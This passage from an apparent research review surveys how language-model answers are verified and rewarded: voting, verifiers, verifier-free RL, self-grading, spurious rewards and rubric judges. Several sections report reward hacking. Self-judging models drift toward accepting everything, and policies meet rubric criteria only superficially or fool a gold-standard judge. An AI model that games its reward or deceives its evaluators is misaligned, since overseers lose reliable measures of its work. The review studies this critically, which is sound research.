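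where $p$ is the model's success rate and $T'(0)$ is the slope of the curve at zero false positives. At $p = 0.2$, a slope of 9 gives the 69% ceiling and a slope of 90 gives 96%. With many attempts, what matters is whether the verifier can tell correct from wrong among its very highest scores. If some correct attempts score above every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Best-of-N and sampling until acceptance have the same limit. For the same average number of attempts, sampling until acceptance does at least as well if the ROC curve is concave, because it can stop early when a good attempt comes up. But its attempts are hard to run in parallel.

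Dorner and colleagues also show that accuracy with a few attempts is a weak predictor of accuracy with many, because the two depend on opposite ends of the curve. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters were equally useful to a small Qwen model at low compute but differed at higher compute. A trial at low compute is therefore a poor way to choose a verifier for a large search.

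The same ceiling can limit training. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the verifier's score passes a threshold, and training includes a KL penalty. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the distribution of the base model's accepted attempts. In the example, this policy would be right 69% of the time in one attempt, whereas sampling from the base model until acceptance takes about four. The verifier would accept all of this policy's outputs, so using it again at the same threshold would not improve accuracy.

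### Majority voting against a verifier

Majority voting needs no verifier, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. In the cookie problem, two of the eight attempts gave the correct answer, 6, and the other six gave 0.5, so the vote returns 0.5. More attempts would make this result more certain. If the wrong attempts had been scattered over many different answers, 6 could have won with a quarter of the votes.

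The accuracy of voting is thus limited to the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one. In Iyengar's MATH example, voting levelled off near 43%, although at least one attempt was eventually correct on 98% of the problems. A verifier could in principle recover much of that difference by picking out rare correct answers.

Real verifiers often do worse than voting. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters and used it on 32 attempts by a model with 32 billion. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions:

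| How the answer is chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| vote weighted by verifier scores | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |

Best-of-N tends to fall behind voting as the number of attempts grows, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score can make it return the wrong answer. A weighted vote adds up the scores behind each answer. Suppose the two cookie attempts that answered 6 score 0.9 each, five of the six wrong attempts score 0.1 each, and the sixth scores 0.95. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer, while the weighted vote returns 6, by 1.8 to 1.45.

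### Do several weak verifiers make a strong one?

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the majority vote accepted more of the correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

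On GPQA, the verifier accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones when it used nine calls. This raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Extra calls raise the maximum accuracy on a problem only when they increase the ratio of correct to wrong answers accepted.

A more elaborate method, Weaver, estimates how accurate each of many weak verifiers is and combines their scores. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% on MATH-500 with four attempts and 93% with 64, compared with about 81% for the judges. But on GPQA it gave about 43%, less than a single judge call (46% to 49%).

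Using a verifier from a different model family can reduce shared mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 finetuned models check solutions on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain as the accuracy of accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. In the example with the 69% ceiling, the gain would be 49 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from another model family. Mathematics and logic benefited more than other subjects.

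Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check by the same model adds less. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### What does the verifier itself cost?

The verifier that Montgomery and colleagues trained added only 2% to the compute used to generate 32 solutions. It is much smaller than the model it checks, produces a single score, and reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. Heimdall, a verifier that writes out its own long reasoning, used over 50% more compute than generating the solutions did. A developer could have used that compute to generate about 50 more solutions.

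On the 2025 AIME, the small verifier combined with voting was the better choice up to a budget equivalent to about 35 solutions. Above that, extra solutions helped less and less, and Heimdall's more careful checks became the better use of the budget.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared a reasoning verifier with majority voting. A Llama model with eight billion parameters needed only a quarter as many solutions with the verifier to perform as well as it did with voting. But each solution was checked 32 times, and each check used twice as many tokens as a solution, so a checked solution took as much compute as 65 unchecked ones. At equal compute, voting performed better when compute was limited. The verifier needed up to eight times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%.

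The pattern was similar for QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, though the verifier used compute more efficiently. The verifier matched voting with four times the compute and gained 2.5% with 16 times. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority.

Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions in these experiments, so any further compute has to be used another way. For the verifier, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as the compute budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, it would then be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often. Very large compute budgets can produce substantial gains even without a specially trained verifier. In *Sample,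 Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above that of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by sampling many answers and having Gemini check them.

### Searching for proofs

Voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore uses most of its calls to check proofs. The first step of its contest search takes 4,096 verification analyses, 64 for each of 64 proofs. In every later round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferably ones that report a flaw, and writes a revised proof for each pair, producing 512 new proofs. If each new proof also gets 64 analyses, a round takes 32,768 analyses, and the maximum of 16 rounds takes over half a million for one problem.

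Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, though a valid proof could fail one by chance, which would prolong the search. They also report that on the other problems the model usually found the real flaws in its own proofs. Detecting a failed proof is useful because the system can then return no proof instead of a wrong one.

They also tested a procedure that used less compute on problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The model wrote a proof, assessed it, and revised it until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit of eight attempts. Scores rose substantially as the limit increased. But the trained verifier assigned those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the contest results, which human experts graded.

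### When is a check worth buying?

Some checks take so many resources that a developer would rather skip the least promising attempts. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a system in which a lightweight reward model scores each attempt and a resource-intensive verifier determines whether an attempt passes. The best policy is to verify an attempt exactly when its chance of passing is high enough to justify the resources needed.

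Suppose generating and scoring an attempt takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 5. Half of the attempts score high and pass the check 35% of the time, while the other half pass 5% of the time. Checking every attempt takes 6 units per attempt, and 20% pass, so each success takes 30 units. Checking only the high scorers takes an average of 3.5 units per attempt, and 17.5% of all attempts are checked and pass, so each success takes 20 units. At 20 units per success, a low scorer's 5% chance of passing is worth only 1 unit, which doesn't justify a 5-unit check. If a check took 0.2 units, checking every attempt would take the least compute per success.

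A similar approach works for code, where running a full set of tests can be slow. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) filters programs with a cheap check and ranks the rest with a trained verifier. This method processed programs 11.64 times as fast as running the full tests, with 8.26% lower accuracy. The filter was necessary because the trained verifier gave high scores to programs that looked almost right but failed when run.

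*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) considers a stream of questions whose subject and difficulty change over time. The method picks one of several cheap verifiers according to its cost and past accuracy. It accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and runs a ground-truth check on those in between. It also checks a few of the accepted and rejected answers at random, since otherwise it could not detect that a cheap verifier had become too lenient. In the experiments, this was cheaper and more accurate than relying on any single cheap verifier. The method needs a ground-truth check that works on new questions, which many applications lack.

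Garg and colleagues use a verifier to decide whether to generate more attempts. Their system starts with two attempts and continues only if the verifier judges both wrong. Voting is a poor basis for this decision because two attempts can agree on the same wrong answer.

The best way to use a verifier can depend on the number of attempts, even between one and four. Iyengar tested a verifier model that scores proposed fixes for the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them. Based on the verifier's measured errors on a small labelled sample, a planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

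## Can a model be trained without any checker?

An ordinary correctness reward needs a reference answer and a checker that compares attempts with it. Several methods train a model on its own attempts without one or both of these:

| Reward | Reference answer? | Separate checker? | What takes the place of the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reference answer | yes | no | the model's own probabilities |
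| Majority vote | no | yes, it compares answers | the model's most common answer |
| Confidence | no | no | how certain the model is of its tokens |
| Self-verification | no | no | the model's own verdicts |
| Random reward | no | no | a coin flip |
| Rubric | no, a list of criteria | a judge model | the judge's verdict on each criterion |

### Rewarding the probability of the right answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which keeps the reference answer but removes the checker. The policy writes its reasoning $z$ and stops before the final answer. A program then appends the reference answer $y^*$, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to $y^*$ after that reasoning.

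If only one answer is correct and it can take only one form, the average reward is the same as with a 0/1 check. After reasoning $z$, the policy would give the answer $y^*$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$ and earn 1, and otherwise earn 0. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that a quarter of attempts at the cookie problem multiply by 12 and then give 6 a probability of 0.9, while the rest don't convert the dozens and give 6 a probability of 0.02. The average reward is 0.24 with either method. But a 0/1 check scores an answer sampled from the policy, and the sampling adds randomness. Its rewards have a variance of about 0.18, compared with 0.15 for VeriFree. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient estimate is also never higher with VeriFree.

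The gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part reinforces reasoning that makes the right answer likely. The second part trains the policy to give the reference answer, as SFT would, but with little weight after bad reasoning. Two earlier methods always gave this second part full weight, so they would have trained the policy to write 6 even after reasoning that led to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why those methods did worse than training that checks answers.

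The equivalence fails when a correct answer can take several forms. If the reference answer is "6" and, after good reasoning, the policy writes "6" 50% of the time and "6 cookies" 40% of the time, a checker that accepts both would give an average reward of 0.9, while VeriFree gives 0.5. Training then favours the wording of the reference answer. In one experiment, adding equivalent forms of each answer to the training data improved results only slightly.

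Long answers are a bigger concern, because the reward multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a reward of only 0.11. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens, so their results don't show how well the method handles longer ones. A related method, RLPR, averages the token probabilities instead. Gupta and Joshi report that its score ranked correct attempts above wrong ones about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier.

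Zhou and colleagues compared VeriFree with training against a finetuned verifier of 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro was:

| Qwen3 base model | Before training | Model-based verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points. These small differences may not come from the check alone, because the comparison runs also penalised answers that differed in length from the reference answer. A stronger verifier might also have done better. Still, VeriFree matched the verifier without keeping a second model in memory.

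Despite its name, VeriFree isn't verifier-free under Setlur and colleagues' definition. It scores the policy's own attempts, and in the simple case its score is the expected correctness reward. Developers still need an answer for every training problem.

### Letting the model vote on the answer

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, the policy's most common answer replaces the reference answer. An attempt earns 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. Three groups of eight attempts at the cookie problem show what can happen:

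| Answers | Majority answer | Rewards that match the true ones |
|---|---|---|
| 6 five times; 0.5, 3 and 12 once each | 6 | 8 of 8 |
| 6 twice; 0.5 six times | 0.5 | 0 of 8 |
| 6 once; 0.5 twice; 3, 4, 12, 24 and 48 once each | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

In the last group, most rewards are right even though the majority answer is wrong, because most of the wrong answers differ from it and correctly earn no reward. Zuo and colleagues use this to explain why TTRL works on hard problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

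The model solved about 13% of the problems, so a reward of 0 for every attempt would have been right about 87% of the time, which makes the second figure less reassuring. In the last group above, the only rewarded attempts are wrong, so the update still makes 0.5 more likely. The useful signal must come mainly from problems where the correct answer wins the vote.

TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, the same model improved almost as much as when trained on the correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. In one run with a smaller model, single attempts after training were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which TTRL starts from.

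Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish within the token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average response fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 as accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original attempts may have been cut off.

### Why training on the vote eventually fails

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse majority-vote training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the best policy for that round gives it probability

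$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose that factor is 2 and the policy answers 0.5 to the cookie problem 75% of the time. If every round reached its optimum, that share would rise to 86% after one round, 92% after two, and 99% after five. He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the policy ends up always giving that answer, whether or not it is correct.

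They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, training with majority-vote rewards worked at least as well as training with correct labels. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Directly rewarding the model's confidence caused other problems. Using the probability of the whole trace as the reward led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led the model to repeat itself.

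Average accuracy can hide this damage. If a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, training on the vote might move them to 100% and 0%. The average rises, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tracks each problem separately. Gupta and Joshi report that it found three models together lost 21.6% of problems and learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

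In He and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable for 600 steps on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more. One run used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on other mathematics problems still rose. So an improvement after training doesn't show that the rewards were correct.

Taking more votes doesn't help when a model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors due to a small sample from errors that would remain with unlimited attempts. In general, the second kind can't be identified without outside supervision, but a small amount of supervision can help considerably. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that requires a Lean proof of the majority answer. One model trained this way averaged 35.40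 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with correct labels. In another study, obtaining labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

Even a system that writes its own problems may depend on correct answers from an outside source. In Li, Liu and colleagues' *CPMöbius* (2026), a "coach" model writes problems and a "player" model trains on them by majority vote. This raised the player's average accuracy by 4.9 points. But the coach's reward depends on how much the player improves on a fixed evaluation set, and measuring that improvement requires those answers.

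### Letting the model grade itself

A model can also judge its own attempts without a reference answer. This works best when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To check an attempt, the model only has to work out whether its expression equals the target given in the question. A finetuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% to above 80% this way.

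Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tried self-verification on instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a checklist, and the model judged whether its response met each item. The reward was based on the share of items it accepted. The test was IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check exactly:

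| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | – | 73.9 |
| the model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| the model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| a frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0 |
| exact rules | 500 | 88.9 |

When the same parameters generate and judge the responses, an update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient. Without safeguards, the model drifted towards accepting every response.

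The safeguards were training on the model's recent judgements, training on judgements with known correct labels, and a penalty for accepting items in failed responses. The method therefore needs no checker during training, but it still relies on outside information. The frozen copy produced no gain, so the model's initial judgements were not enough to learn from.

### Random rewards that raised scores

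With random rewards, the average policy-gradient update should be zero. Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| What the reward was for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the majority answer | 27.1 |
| a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| the required format | 13.8 |

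The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference.

**Clipping may strengthen existing habits.** GRPO's clip stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved about 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 before the clip stops it, but it can rise freely because its upper limit, 1.08, is above 1. A token at 0.05 has a limit in both directions. Random rewards can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. In *Spurious Rewards*, the model already wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of responses, and this rose to over 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping bias is too small to explain the effect and that a strong model produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

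**The model may have seen the test problems.** In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, both completed none. They then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, didn't improve reliably with random rewards, and got worse with reversed rewards.

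**The starting score may have been too low.** Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat format lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so part of the gain from training came from adapting to that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training.

Contamination can't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 checkpoints on synthetic problems. They gave the same attempts and random rewards to two checkpoints, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after more focused training had begun. With attempts written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. The best of the later checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Random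 rewards can evidently bring out an ability that a model already has, but most runs gained far less than the best one, and a developer would need correct answers to know which run to keep.

### What should a study of verification compare?

Given these results, studies that credit verification with a gain may overstate its contribution. In *Spurious Rewards*, correct labels improved the model by 29.1 points, but random ones improved it by 21.4. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate than the full 29.1 of what the information in the labels contributed on that test.

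A study therefore needs a run with random rewards, a carefully prompted starting model, and test problems newer than the model. It also needs more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

The TTRL result on the 2024 AIME comes from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 20% of that exam's truncated problems word for word. Contamination is a less likely explanation for TTRL's gains on Llama. Xiong and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compare RAFT with GRPO. Contamination would affect both methods, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either method's gain over the base model. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* makes a stronger case for correctness labels, because it used synthetic problems and found essentially no improvement from random rewards.

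### Essays and advice

An essay or a piece of advice has no reference answer to match, and a majority vote makes little sense when every response is different. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good response should do, and have a judge model decide which criteria each response meets. For a question about a persistent headache, the criteria might include asking how long it has lasted and naming the symptoms that need urgent care.

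The IFEval results show that this can work well when the criteria cover the whole task. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, checklist rewards recovered about three quarters of the gain from exact rules. Criteria for medical advice are harder to write. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they didn't.

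A policy can also satisfy the rubric without giving better advice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied medical rubrics in which 90.2% of the criteria required something to be present and only 8.6% required something to be absent, so a response could meet many of them simply by including more material. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response had not actually met grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge avoided that trend but could not make up for what the rubric left out, and judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

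In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Weaker training rewards for open-ended tasks could be one cause. The gap is hard to measure because scores for open-ended work usually come from judges that a policy can also learn to fool. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons by fooling even the judge the researchers had treated as the gold standard.
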